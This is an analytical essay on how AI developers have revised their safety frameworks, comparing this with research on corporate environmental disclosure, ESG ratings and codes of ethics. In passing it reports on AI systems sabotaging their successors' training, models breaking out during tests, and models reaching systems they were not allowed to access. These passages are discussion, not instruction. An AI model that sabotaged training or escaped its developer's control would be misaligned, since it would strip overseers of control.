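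In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund narrowly side with Anthropic. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Still, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will no longer cause the same scandal.

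Karnofsky's argument about pressure is the strongest part of his case, but it also supports a different conclusion. If a company cannot judge its own models fairly when the answer might stop its work, it could drop the requirement to stop or have someone else judge them. Anthropic mostly dropped the requirement. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers extremely capable models and Anthropic has heavily redacted it. In April 2026, Anthropic went a little further and let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request such reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

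Anthropic has met some of the goals that replaced the old commitments. It planned to build, by January 2027, a way of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match everything that outside bounty hunters found. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished this in October 2026. That supports Karnofsky's view that a non-binding goal can get work done. It is weaker evidence that such a goal can make a company hold something back, since this one required Anthropic to build something.

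Pausing may also harm Anthropic less than it feared. Its shares rose when it announced a delay to its next model in November 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But investors were reacting to a delay of about six weeks, whereas the pause that worried Karnofsky might have lasted years.

### Retreats elsewhere and clauses about competitors

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. The changes differ in extent. OpenAI's framework still calls for a halt at the Critical threshold, and Google DeepMind's most recent revision did more to strengthen its framework than to weaken it.

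Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks to let their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Since 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

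Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's clause to a footnote in its first policy, which allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. Version 2.0 extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards that it will raise in certain circumstances, whereas it used to begin with strong ones that it could lower if rivals fell short. For instance, if it has a clear lead in building an extremely capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while the lead lasts.

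A promise that depends on competitors' conduct is easier to believe than an unconditional one, because the company can keep it without losing its market. But the least careful competitor may determine whether the promise applies. Suppose a company has four rivals, and each has a 20% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The company would then be free of its promise in most years, even if it would keep it in every other circumstance.

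Karnofsky says that Anthropic's clauses signal its intentions but don't solve the coordination problem, because a company can seldom tell how good its competitors' safeguards are. This uncertainty also makes it easy for a company that wants to loosen its rules to argue that a rival has already loosened its own.

### Changes to the lists of risks

Revisions also add and remove risk areas. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025 and restored it thirteen months later, as harmful manipulation, in the framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. Its return is therefore better evidence that the law changed than that OpenAI changed its view of the danger.

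Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy added sabotage by AI systems as a risk area, for example a model interfering with the training of its successor. It split chemical and biological weapons into two categories and dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It also dropped its references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had not made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the policy. Zhu adds that Anthropic's account of the changes did not mention that it had also dropped a related promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Six days after version 3.0, Anthropic added early risk tiers for harmful manipulation to its separate compliance document, so a count of risk areas in the main policy alone would miss them.

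Anthropic still acted on cyber risks after removing cyber operations from its policy. It delayed its next model in November 2026 to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. OpenAI, by contrast, added loss of control as a risk area but then published no rating for it.

A framework's scope can also shrink without any change to its list or version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with an edited file that was also labelled version 1.1. The edit removed the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covered, so a model that only equalled the most capable ones was no longer covered.

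### Telling adaptation from retreat

Companies defend revisions to their frameworks as honest learning. Karnofsky wants readers to judge each change on its merits and warns that rigid commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out not to help. AI developers wrote the first frameworks with almost no experience of applying one, so some of the rules were bound to be mistaken.

Anthropic's 2024 revision shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company changed a commitment because it learned something or because the commitment was inconvenient. The company reviewed its own compliance and disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of well. It also admitted that some tests were not designed to provide the safety margin its policy required,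 and it replaced that margin with a more general requirement, saying the science could not support precise predictions. Both explanations are plausible, but in both cases Anthropic relaxed a requirement it had just failed to meet.

The release of Claude Opus 4 raises a similar question, although it is otherwise one of the better examples of a company following its framework. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter security standard for the first time and, in the same month, narrowed it to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It published a redline of the change and argued that the threat it was guarding against involved large numbers of users, who were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic had a strong reason to accept it that month, because the narrower standard was easier to meet.

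Three-quarters of the changes weakened commitments, which is some evidence against the benign account that developers were simply learning. Developers who were learning would sometimes discover that a risk was worse than they had thought, particularly in years when their models improved so quickly. However, if the first drafts were too strict, honest learning would also produce mostly weaker commitments, and Zhu warns that no theory predicts an even split.

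A reader would need a list of every material change and its direction, along with the old text, to judge a revision. Zhu found that Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0, at about 14,000 words, still did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes under the strict measure. Google DeepMind reported that it had "sharpened" its thresholds in a revision that removed a number from one of them. The old threshold referred to AI progress accelerating substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". Zhu proposes that regulators require a full list of changes, which goes further than the justification that current rules require.

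The reader would also need to know what the company had learned, and whether the old commitment was about to become a burden. A change looks more like adaptation if the company can point to a test result or a failed safeguard, and made the change when no model was near the threshold. By that standard, Anthropic's decision to drop the pause is a mixed case. It acted before any model had required a pause, which Karnofsky considers more honest than waiting until the last moment. But its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and it had mainly learned that compliance would be extremely expensive.

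The best evidence of whether a revision was a retreat would be what the company did afterward. A company that stopped promising a test because it was uninformative should be able to show what it now does instead. If it simply stopped testing, the revision was a retreat, whatever reasons it gave. Few outsiders can check this at present, because companies seldom publish how many people or how much computing power they devote to each risk.

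Any comparison between frameworks and conduct also goes out of date when the frameworks are revised. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks in late 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have all since replaced theirs. Anthropic's score, the highest of the twelve, is for an earlier policy in which the company still promised to pause.

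## Evidence from environmental and social disclosure

Only twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks, and they keep rewriting them. Researchers who study environmental and social disclosure ask a similar question, whether companies that disclose more behave better, and they have much more data. Hundreds of companies have reported their pollution and treatment of workers over several decades, and governments have independently measured some of the same things.

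### How researchers score disclosure

Researchers score a company's disclosure using an index, a list of items the company might report, such as an environmental policy, the quantity of toxic waste it released and the fines it paid in the past year. They read the company's reports and add up points for the items they find. A simple index gives one point per item, so it measures breadth much as a count of the risk areas in an AI developer's framework does.

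The researchers then need a measure of performance that does not depend on what the company chose to say. They often use emissions, injuries, or violations recorded by government inspectors. Emissions have to be adjusted for the size of the business, because a company can emit less than another in total but more per dollar of revenue. For example, a company that emits 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide on revenue of $10 billion emits 200 tonnes per million dollars, while one that emits 1 million tonnes on $2 billion emits 500.

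How much a company reports also depends on factors unrelated to its conduct, such as its size and industry. The Economics Observatory, which summarises economic research for the public, notes that companies in heavily regulated industries tend to cover more topics. Companies in controversial industries such as tobacco and alcohol also report more, to shape their reputations. Researchers therefore try to compare companies of similar size in the same industry.

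### Why studies of polluters disagree

Patten (2002), in *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, found that companies with worse environmental performance disclosed more. Clarkson and colleagues (2008) studied 191 companies in the five most polluting US industries and found instead that the cleaner ones disclosed more.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted. Clarkson and colleagues scored only what companies disclosed voluntarily. Heavy polluters have more lawsuits, fines and clean-up costs, and US securities law requires listed companies to report some of them. An index that includes these items will therefore tend to rise with pollution, even if no company is trying to influence anyone. Clarkson and colleagues also designed their index to favour facts and figures that an outsider can check over general statements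 of concern.

An invented example shows how these choices can reverse the result. The table gives the number of items that two companies disclose.

| Type of item | Cleaner company | Dirtier company |
|---|---|---|
| Required by law, such as fines and lawsuits | 1 | 5 |
| Voluntary general statements | 2 | 6 |
| Voluntary figures that outsiders can check | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 13 |

The dirtier company discloses more items in total, 13 to 10. The cleaner company leads 9 to 8 if we exclude items required by law, and 7 to 2 if we count only figures that outsiders can check. Depending on the count used, a researcher could report a negative, near-zero or strong positive relationship between disclosure and environmental performance from the same two sets of documents.

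Signalling theory would explain why the checkable items work best. Any company can write that it cares about rivers, but one that publishes its discharges into them gives its critics evidence to use against it. Clarkson and colleagues also found patterns that signalling theory does not explain but that fit legitimacy theory, under which companies publish more to repair their standing. For example, according to a university press release on the team's work, *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most, Says New Study from UofT’s Rotman School*, companies that had disclosed because of bad publicity tended to offer more "soft" information that is hard to verify, and they did not necessarily become cleaner.

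A study's result can also depend on how it measures performance. A review of this research with the same main title as Patten's paper, *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, suggests that inconsistent measures of performance explain the contradictory findings. A company might release little toxic waste and still have a long record of violations, so two researchers could reasonably disagree about whether it was clean.

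A list of risk areas in an AI framework is more like a set of general statements than a set of checkable figures. Adding "loss of control" to the list gives outsiders nothing to compare with the developer's practice, whereas they can check a promise to keep a model's score on a named test below a given number, such as the one xAI made. The environmental research gives good reason to expect that the number of topics would be a poor predictor of conduct, and longer lists might even go with worse conduct if developers added topics after incidents. The number of checkable commitments would probably be a better predictor.

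Companies that had already cut their pollution may have been more willing to publish their figures, so the positive result does not show that disclosure reduced pollution. The same selection effect complicates the comparison of AI developers.

### Reporting reductions while emissions rise

Checkable figures can also mislead if a company chooses which ones to publish. From the 1990s, the US Department of Energy ran a registry where companies could voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reported cuts with the companies' actual emissions and found that participants could disclose selectively, reporting reductions while increasing their emissions. Companies that stayed out of the registry reduced their emissions more than those that took part.

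A company can truthfully report an emissions cut while its total emissions rise. For example, a power company with ten plants might refit one and cut that plant's emissions by 50,000 tonnes, while growing demand raises emissions at the other nine by 200,000 tonnes. If it reports only the refit, it discloses a reduction of 50,000 tonnes in a year when its total rose by 150,000, and an auditor who checked the refitted plant would confirm the figure.

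The registry result weakens the case for treating voluntary participation as a sign of good conduct. It also suggests checking what share of an AI developer's activity its disclosure covers. A developer could publish careful tests of every model it releases but say little about the models it uses internally. OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face breach had a gap of this kind, since it did not cover the tests in which the models broke out.

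Companies with poor records may also choose what to disclose based on how much it matters financially, rather than simply publishing good news and hiding bad news. Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, found support for this explanation among US companies listed on the two main New York exchanges. They suggest that poor performers choose this way because they face pressure to disclose but want to avoid financial harm. If so, a poor performer's report could be long, and frank in places, and still be a bad guide to the problems that matter most to investors.

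### Ratings that reward disclosure

Many investors rely on ESG scores instead of reading companies' reports. In these scores, a rating firm sums up a company's environmental, social and governance record. They resemble the scorecards for AI developers, since both reduce many documents to a number or a grade.

In *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022) compared the holdings of 147 US mutual funds that described themselves as ESG funds with those of 2,428 other funds from 2010 to 2018. They compared funds run by the same manager in the same year and controlled for the share of technology, fossil-fuel and "sin" stocks. The table shows how the ESG funds' holdings differed, as a share of their value.

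| Companies held | ESG funds compared with other funds |
|---|---|
| Disclosed their direct carbon emissions | 9.3 percentage points more |
| Broke any federal law covered by the data | 2.6 points more |
| Broke labour laws | 3.8 points more |
| Broke environmental laws | No clear difference |
| Broke consumer protection laws | 2.3 points less |

The ESG funds' companies disclosed more about their emissions, but their direct emissions per dollar of revenue were no lower, and their indirect emissions, from sources such as suppliers and transport, were higher. The differences are modest, and the ESG funds' companies did better on consumer protection. Still, an investor who bought an ESG fund to support companies that treat their workers well would, on average, have held companies that treated workers slightly worse than those in an ordinary fund from the same manager.

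The ESG funds did hold companies with higher ESG scores, so Raghunandan and Rajgopal examined what predicted those scores by comparing each company with itself in different years. A company's score from Asset4, one of the two rating products they studied, was about 3.9 points higher in years when the company disclosed its direct emissions. That is a large effect, since ESG funds' holdings outscored those of other funds by only about 4.5 points. Scores also rose with a separate measure of how much ESG information the company had published. They did not fall when the company paid more in penalties for breaking federal law, nor did they rise when its emissions per dollar of revenue were lower.

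Because this test measures changes within a company, it could miss the accuracy of a rating firm that gave a persistent offender a low score every year. Many of the penalties were also small, with a median below $20,000 for labour violations, so a rating firm might reasonably have ignored them. But the results for the funds do not depend on changes within companies, and they also link high scores with more violations.

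The same thing could happen with AI scorecards, which also rely heavily on what companies publish. Grades are safest to use when they depend on evidence the developer did not write.

Outside certification appeared to be a better guide to emissions than funds' own descriptions. Funds with a low-carbon label from the fund research company Morningstar held companies with lower direct emissions per dollar of revenue than ordinary funds did, while funds that only described themselves as investing in sustainable industries did not. However, Morningstar awarded the label partly based on emissions during the study period, which explains some of the difference.

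### Companies that signed a broad statement

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The group had previously put shareholders first, but the 181 original signatories committed to delivering value to all their stakeholders, including employees and communities. The statement was broad and had no thresholds or deadlines, so it is a reasonable test of whether companies that affirm many principles also behave well.

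*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 of the signatories with 3,961 other listed companies. Signatories are unusually large, so the researchers gave more weight to similar companies so that the two groups matched on size, profitability, growth and several other characteristics. They then looked at violations of federal law in 2018, the year before the statement, and in 2020, the year after.

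Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to have committed a violation in a given year. The gap was 14.3 points for labour laws and 10.8 points for environmental laws. The overall gap did not shrink after they signed. Signatories also spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying and had higher emissions per dollar of revenue. There is some evidence that they cut their total emissions after signing, but not their emissions per dollar of revenue, so they may just have produced less.

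Some of the gap in violations could reflect how the companies operate. A company with 500 warehouses gives inspectors more chances to find a violation than one with five, even if the two have the same market value. Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they matched companies by number of employees, which partly addresses this problem. They also found no difference between the groups in major settlements over wages or discrimination, so the signatories' record was not worse for every kind of misconduct. The lack of improvement after signing is harder to explain by differences in operations, because a company's number of warehouses would affect its record both before and after it signed. But one or two years is a short time for a large company to change, and the pandemic disrupted both groups.

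Another 59 companies signed later, after seeing how the public reacted. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the 40 late signatories they could study were no worse than companies that never signed, though with so few companies the test could easily have missed a difference. If signing early was risky, signalling theory would predict that the early signatories were the better companies, but the data suggest the opposite.

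Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same statement. They found that signatories performed better on employees, communities, human rights and emissions, and that signing predicted further improvement in their treatment of employees and communities. But they measured performance with ESG scores from Refinitiv, the successor to Asset4. If those scores rise when a company discloses more, as the research on funds found, signatories could have raised their scores by publishing more.

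Dammann and Lawrence also report one finding that does not depend on scores. Signatories were slightly more likely than other listed companies to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Leaving was a real and sometimes expensive decision, so signing the statement may have been some indication of how companies would behave when the public was watching. A wage-law violation at a single site gets much less attention, so the two studies could both be right about different kinds of conduct, which is what we would expect from decoupling.

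### When governments require disclosure

Unlike a voluntary program, a legal requirement leaves companies little choice about whether to disclose, so researchers can compare companies that had to disclose with similar ones that did not. They usually use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose annual violations fell from 10 to 8 at the affected companies after the law took effect, and from 10 to 9 at unaffected ones. Researchers would attribute a reduction of one to the law, since the other reduction would probably have happened anyway. The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

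Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) studied safety in US mines in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a provision in that year's Dodd-Frank Act, which mainly concerns financial regulation. The provision required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the company had to announce it within four business days.

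The government's mine safety agency had already been publishing the information online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited its website, which listed individual mines, and it took some work to connect a mine with the company that owned it.

The affected mines had about 11% fewer violations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries than mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Christensen and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' safety records had been trending differently in the ten years before the law. They also found that the two groups had responded alike to an earlier set of fatal accidents and a new safety law in 2006, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because large public companies reacted more strongly to the disaster.

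The improvement came with lower output per hour, which Christensen and colleagues estimate raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. (Their abstract gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, but the fuller explanation in the text is probably right.) Pressure from investors may have led companies to improve. When a company announced an imminent danger, its shares fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment.

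A study of the UK's carbon reporting rule found a similar result. From late 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a major stock exchange had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) compared 24 of these companies with just over 100 listed companies elsewhere in the EU, from 2009 to 2018. The EU's carbon trading system already required industrial sites across Europe to have their emissions independently verified, so the researchers could add up the verified figures for the sites each company owned instead of relying on its annual reports.

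The companies subject to the rule cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions per unit of sales fell by about 10%, so the companies had not just shrunk. Their gross margins did not change significantly, although a small cost could easily go undetected in a sample of 24 companies. Downar and colleagues estimated a reduction of 14–18% in an earlier version of the paper, so the estimate depends on the method of analysis.

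Some of the apparent reduction may also be emissions that moved elsewhere. The figures cover only emissions from a company's own European sites, so a factory that shut down its generator and bought electricity would appear cleaner. Downar and colleagues could not rule out that companies had shifted emissions to sites outside Europe. The same law also required new reports on human rights and staff diversity, and the researchers could not rule out that its wider environmental requirements had some influence.

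More than two-thirds of the British companies had already been reporting on their emissions to a voluntary programme, the Carbon Disclosure Project. Downar and colleagues cite related work by Grewal, who looked only at companies that had disclosed voluntarily and found that the British ones reported larger reductions after the rule than those elsewhere. Publicity could evidently achieve more than voluntary disclosure had, perhaps because the programme had no binding standards for what its members reported.

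These two studies are the best evidence that disclosure can improve conduct, but neither tests whether broader disclosure improves it more. Both laws required each company to gather facts that were already public into one record and include it in a document that investors read. The mining rule covered a narrow subject in detail. If anything, the results suggest that a regulator could achieve more by making one important number prominent than by adding topics to a report.

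A Chinese rule is a closer test of breadth, because it made some companies publish general reports on their social responsibility. According to Downar and colleagues, a 2018 study by Chen and others found that water pollution and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities where those companies were based, and that the companies became less profitable. A broad requirement can therefore have effects too, but the study doesn't show whether requiring reports on pollution alone would have reduced pollution as much.

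### What carries over to AI developers

The finding most likely to apply to AI developers is that checkable disclosures are more informative than general statements, because they are harder to fake. That reason isn't specific to factories. Selective reporting is also at least as easy for an AI developer as for a power company, since outsiders can see a power plant's chimney but can't see an internal training run.

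The effects of mandatory disclosure are harder to transfer to AI. Downar and colleagues point out that greenhouse gases are unusual among the things companies report on because they have physical units, accepted measurement rules and accredited outside verifiers. Most social outcomes and most safety work inside AI companies have none of these. There is no agreed unit for how close a model is to escaping its developer's control, and a developer can change the test, as xAI did when it moved to a modified version of MASK. If a law required each developer to publish a single figure for loss of control, readers could not compare the figures between companies, or even from year to year for the same company.

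Some parts of AI safety practice can be measured, though. A developer could report how many days passed between a model's release and its system card, how long outside testers had access to the model before release, or what share of its internal use of AI agents it monitors. OpenAI has already published an estimate of the computing overhead of its extra monitoring. These figures measure effort rather than safety, as a mine's spending on ventilation does, but outsiders would still learn more from them than from a list of risk areas.

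A company that has to publish one measure may neglect what it does not have to publish. Christensen and colleagues tested for this in mines and found that violations owners could leave out of their financial reports did not increase. Injuries also fell, although the law was mainly about violations. Many precautions that prevent violations in a mine also prevent injuries. In AI, improving one aspect of safety is less likely to improve another. A developer that had to publish how often its model refuses dangerous requests could train it to refuse more often, but this would do little to stop the model from acting harmfully on its own.

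Mines also have enough accidents for researchers to detect a 13% reduction. The catastrophes that AI frameworks address have not happened, so researchers could not measure a decline in them. They would have to count lesser events instead, such as a model gaining access to systems it was not supposed to reach, and assume that whatever prevents those events also prevents catastrophes.

An AI developer could also lower those counts by monitoring less, because it finds most of its own incidents. A mine owner can't reduce its citations this way, because government inspectors visit every underground coal or metal mine in the US at least four times a year and write the citations that the owner must publish. The mining result would be a reasonable guide to AI only if someone other than the developer did much of the monitoring.

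## Evidence from corporate codes and industry self-regulation

Safety frameworks mostly set rules for what a developer will do. Corporate codes of ethics are closer to them in this respect than environmental reports, which mostly describe what a company has done. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) defines a business code as a formal document that a company writes to guide its managers and employees on multiple issues. Some industries also have a shared code, which companies adopt by joining an association or programme. Researchers have studied whether companies with either kind of code behave better, and a few have measured how much a code covers.

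### Why studies of company codes conflict

Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 findings on whether company codes work. Codes were effective in 35% of them and weakly related to better results in 16%. In 33%, researchers found no significant relationship, and in 14% the results were mixed. One study found that a code could be counterproductive. (The review lists one paper under three of these headings and another under two, so it covers 76 separate studies.)

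The researchers measured success in very different ways, so these percentages shouldn't be treated as the odds that a code will work. About 61% of the studies relied on people's perceptions of what happened at work, and only four used fairly objective data, such as legal actions or share prices. Questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods, especially when they asked people to judge their own company's code. In a 1980 survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with theirs.

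Some negative findings are also weaker than they look. In a 1982 experiment that Kaptein and Schwartz describe, participants imagined that their boss had overstated a project's profits and wanted them to sign the false figures and destroy the real ones. The researchers told one group that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the boss's superior the truth. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%, and the researchers concluded that codes were not really effective. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment showed only that a manager has more influence than a code.

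Few researchers have followed a company before and after it introduced a code. One exception is a study of Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands, where damage to company vehicles fell by 25% in the six months after the code took effect. Vehicle damage is a more objective measure than opinion, but Kaptein and Schwartz mention no comparison with a similar airport, so something else may have caused the fall. Kaptein co-wrote the Schiphol study and, as a director at the consultancy KPMG Integrity, had helped more than 40 companies develop codes. He therefore had a professional interest in finding that codes work. This makes the modest results of his later research more persuasive.

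### Counting the topics in a code

A code can cover many topics, such as bribery, harassment and pollution, much as a safety framework can cover many risk areas. In a 1987 study that Kaptein and Schwartz describe, Mathews looked for a relationship between US manufacturers' codes and the civil actions that four federal agencies took against them from 1973 to 1980. Her analysis took account of how many of 64 possible topics each code covered. Neither having a code nor its content had a significant effect. (Kaptein and Schwartz give the sample as 485 companies, though Kaptein's later work gives it as 202.)

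Mathews's study is unusually close to the question about AI developers, because she measured breadth from the companies' documents and conduct from regulators' records. But a company facing legal action has an extra reason to write a code. If some companies wrote long codes for that reason, their legal trouble could have hidden a real benefit of broader codes.

*From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) tested the breadth of corporate codes with a survey of 2,390 people working for US organisations with more than 200 employees. Respondents rated how often they had seen different kinds of misconduct in the past year, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They also answered questions about their employer's code, including which of 20 topics it covered, how well the company explained it and whether managers supported it.

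The table gives two figures for each factor. The first is its simple correlation with misconduct, where a negative number means employees saw less misconduct when the factor was higher. The second is a standardised coefficient, which estimates how misconduct varies with that factor when the others in the table, and age, gender, location and rank, stay the same.

| What employees reported | Correlation with misconduct | Coefficient with other factors held constant |
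|---|---|---|
| The company has a code | −0.150 | 0.051 |
| Number of topics covered | −0.300 | −0.055 |
| Frequency of communication about the code | −0.167 | 0.056 |
| Quality of that communication | −0.388 | −0.097 |
| Support from senior managers | −0.466 | −0.167 |
| Support from local managers | −0.523 | −0.365 |

Employees whose employers had broader codes reported less misconduct, but most of that relationship disappeared once Kaptein accounted for communication and management. With the other factors equal, an employee whose employer's code covered about five more of the 20 topics would report misconduct only 0.03 points lower on the five-point scale. A comparable difference in local managers' support was associated with misconduct 0.2 points lower.

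The link between breadth and misconduct also seemed to depend on that support. Among employees who rated their local managers' support in the lowest quarter, the number of topics had no significant relationship with misconduct. Where both local and senior managers gave little support, no feature of the code had a significant relationship with misconduct. A broad code may help managers who already want to enforce it, but it did not appear to compensate for a lack of management support.

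The survey probably exaggerates the importance of managers. Kaptein measured support partly by asking whether managers were good role models and would never authorise unethical conduct, which is close to asking whether they behaved well. Each employee also answered every question, so one who disliked the company might have given it low marks on everything.

The measure of breadth is also a problem, because Kaptein counted a topic as missing if employees were unsure whether the code covered it. A code with 20 topics that nobody had read would therefore score as narrow, so some of the apparent benefit of breadth may come from employees knowing the code well. Counting the risk areas in an AI developer's framework doesn't measure how well its staff know them.

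*Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011), the published version of this research, reports that all the factors together explained 32% of the variation in observed misconduct, while having a code explained very little by itself. It also concludes that codes can become counterproductive. The small positive coefficients in the table are consistent with that, but they may instead arise because employees who often hear about a code are better at recognising misconduct and so report more of it.

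Investors may also place a higher value on companies with broader codes. Kaptein cites a study of 240 Canadian companies in which those whose codes mentioned more values had a higher market value relative to the book value of their assets. That could strongly influence what a company chooses to publish, but it is weak evidence of how the company behaves.

### Counting the working parts of an ethics programme

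In 2015 the same researcher published a survey of 5,065 employees of US companies that comes closest to testing breadth in the research on codes. It found that the more components a company's ethics programme had, the less misconduct its employees observed. But these components were working parts of the programme rather than topics in the code. There were nine:

- a code of ethics
- training and communication
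- policies that hold staff accountable for misconduct
- monitoring and auditing
- policies for investigating and correcting problems
- an ethics officer or office
- a line for reporting concerns
- incentives for ethical behaviour
- screening of job applicants

The first five were directly related to less misconduct, and accountability policies had the strongest relationship. The ethics office, reporting line and incentives were only indirectly related to it, and screening was unrelated.

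A company can broaden its ethics policy by adding a topic to its code, such as human rights, without hiring anyone or changing anyone's job. It can also add a process that someone has to run, such as a reporting line with staff to answer calls. The survey is evidence only for the second kind of breadth.

The number of parts a company has can mislead even when the parts work. A company with a code, an ethics officer, a reporting line, incentives and screening has the same total as one with a code, training, accountability policies, monitoring and investigations, but only the second has all five parts that were directly related to less misconduct. US companies also tend to add the parts in roughly the same order, so those with high totals are likely to be the ones with accountability policies. Those policies could explain much of the apparent benefit of having more parts.

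In AI developers' frameworks, the process elements that METR counts resemble these working parts, whereas risk areas resemble topics. The survey therefore gives some reason to expect process elements to predict conduct better than risk areas do, as they did in the comparison with White House follow-through. However, METR counted what frameworks describe, while the survey recorded what employees said about their own workplaces.

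The survey results may partly reflect a selection effect, since managers who already care about ethics may build fuller programmes. A company might also build a full programme after a scandal, which would make the programme look less effective than it is.

### What happens when people read a code

Experiments avoid the problem of companies choosing their own codes, because the researcher decides at random who sees one. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions.

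The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Most of the professionals were over 40. Participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer and then responded to 11 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. In one, a developer could either download data onto a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office. About half first saw a short version of the ACM code, with a link to the full text.

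The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or professionals. McNamara and colleagues also tracked whether students had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page. The result did not change when they excluded the two students who had done neither.

Some vignettes left little room for improvement. Only one of the 63 students chose to take the data home, and that student had not seen the code. There was more room in a vignette about software designed to cheat a test, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Based on the response counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write the software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it (38%). The code therefore did not produce anything like a consensus against cheating.

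However, the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% interval for the difference on that vignette runs from 13 percentage points fewer people willing to cheat to 24 points more. A code that led one developer in ten to refuse could be valuable to a company, but this experiment would probably not have detected an effect that small.

McNamara and colleagues gave the comparison group an ethical message too, telling them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The experiment therefore tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement, not whether ethical guidance works at all. An older experiment suggests that a general statement can make a difference. According to Kaptein and Schwartz, business students who received a letter from a fictional company president supporting ethical behaviour made more ethical decisions about paying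 kickbacks than students whose letter did not mention ethics.

A vignette can isolate the immediate effect of reading a document on what people say they would do. It leaves out months of training, colleagues who cite the code in meetings, and the fear of being fired for breaking it, which are the main ways an AI developer's framework might influence its staff. The experiment is good evidence that the text alone is unlikely to have much effect, but weak evidence about a code that a company enforces.

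The wording and presentation of a code may matter more than its existence. In a later experiment with 1,005 managers at a multinational European company, researchers varied a code's design. Having a code made no difference by itself, but some features did, including positive illustrations and wording that offered guidance instead of threatening sanctions. Mentioning a whistle-blowing channel, which broadened what the code covered, had no effect on managers' intentions or their willingness to report misconduct.

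### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Industry codes let researchers compare many companies that have made the same promises with many that have not. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a programme that the main US chemical trade association created in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. One cause was the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company.

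Responsible Care was broad, with ten guiding principles and six codes that covered pollution, process safety, employees' health, emergency planning, distribution and customers' handling of products. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no level of performance that companies had to reach. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by redesigning its production or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

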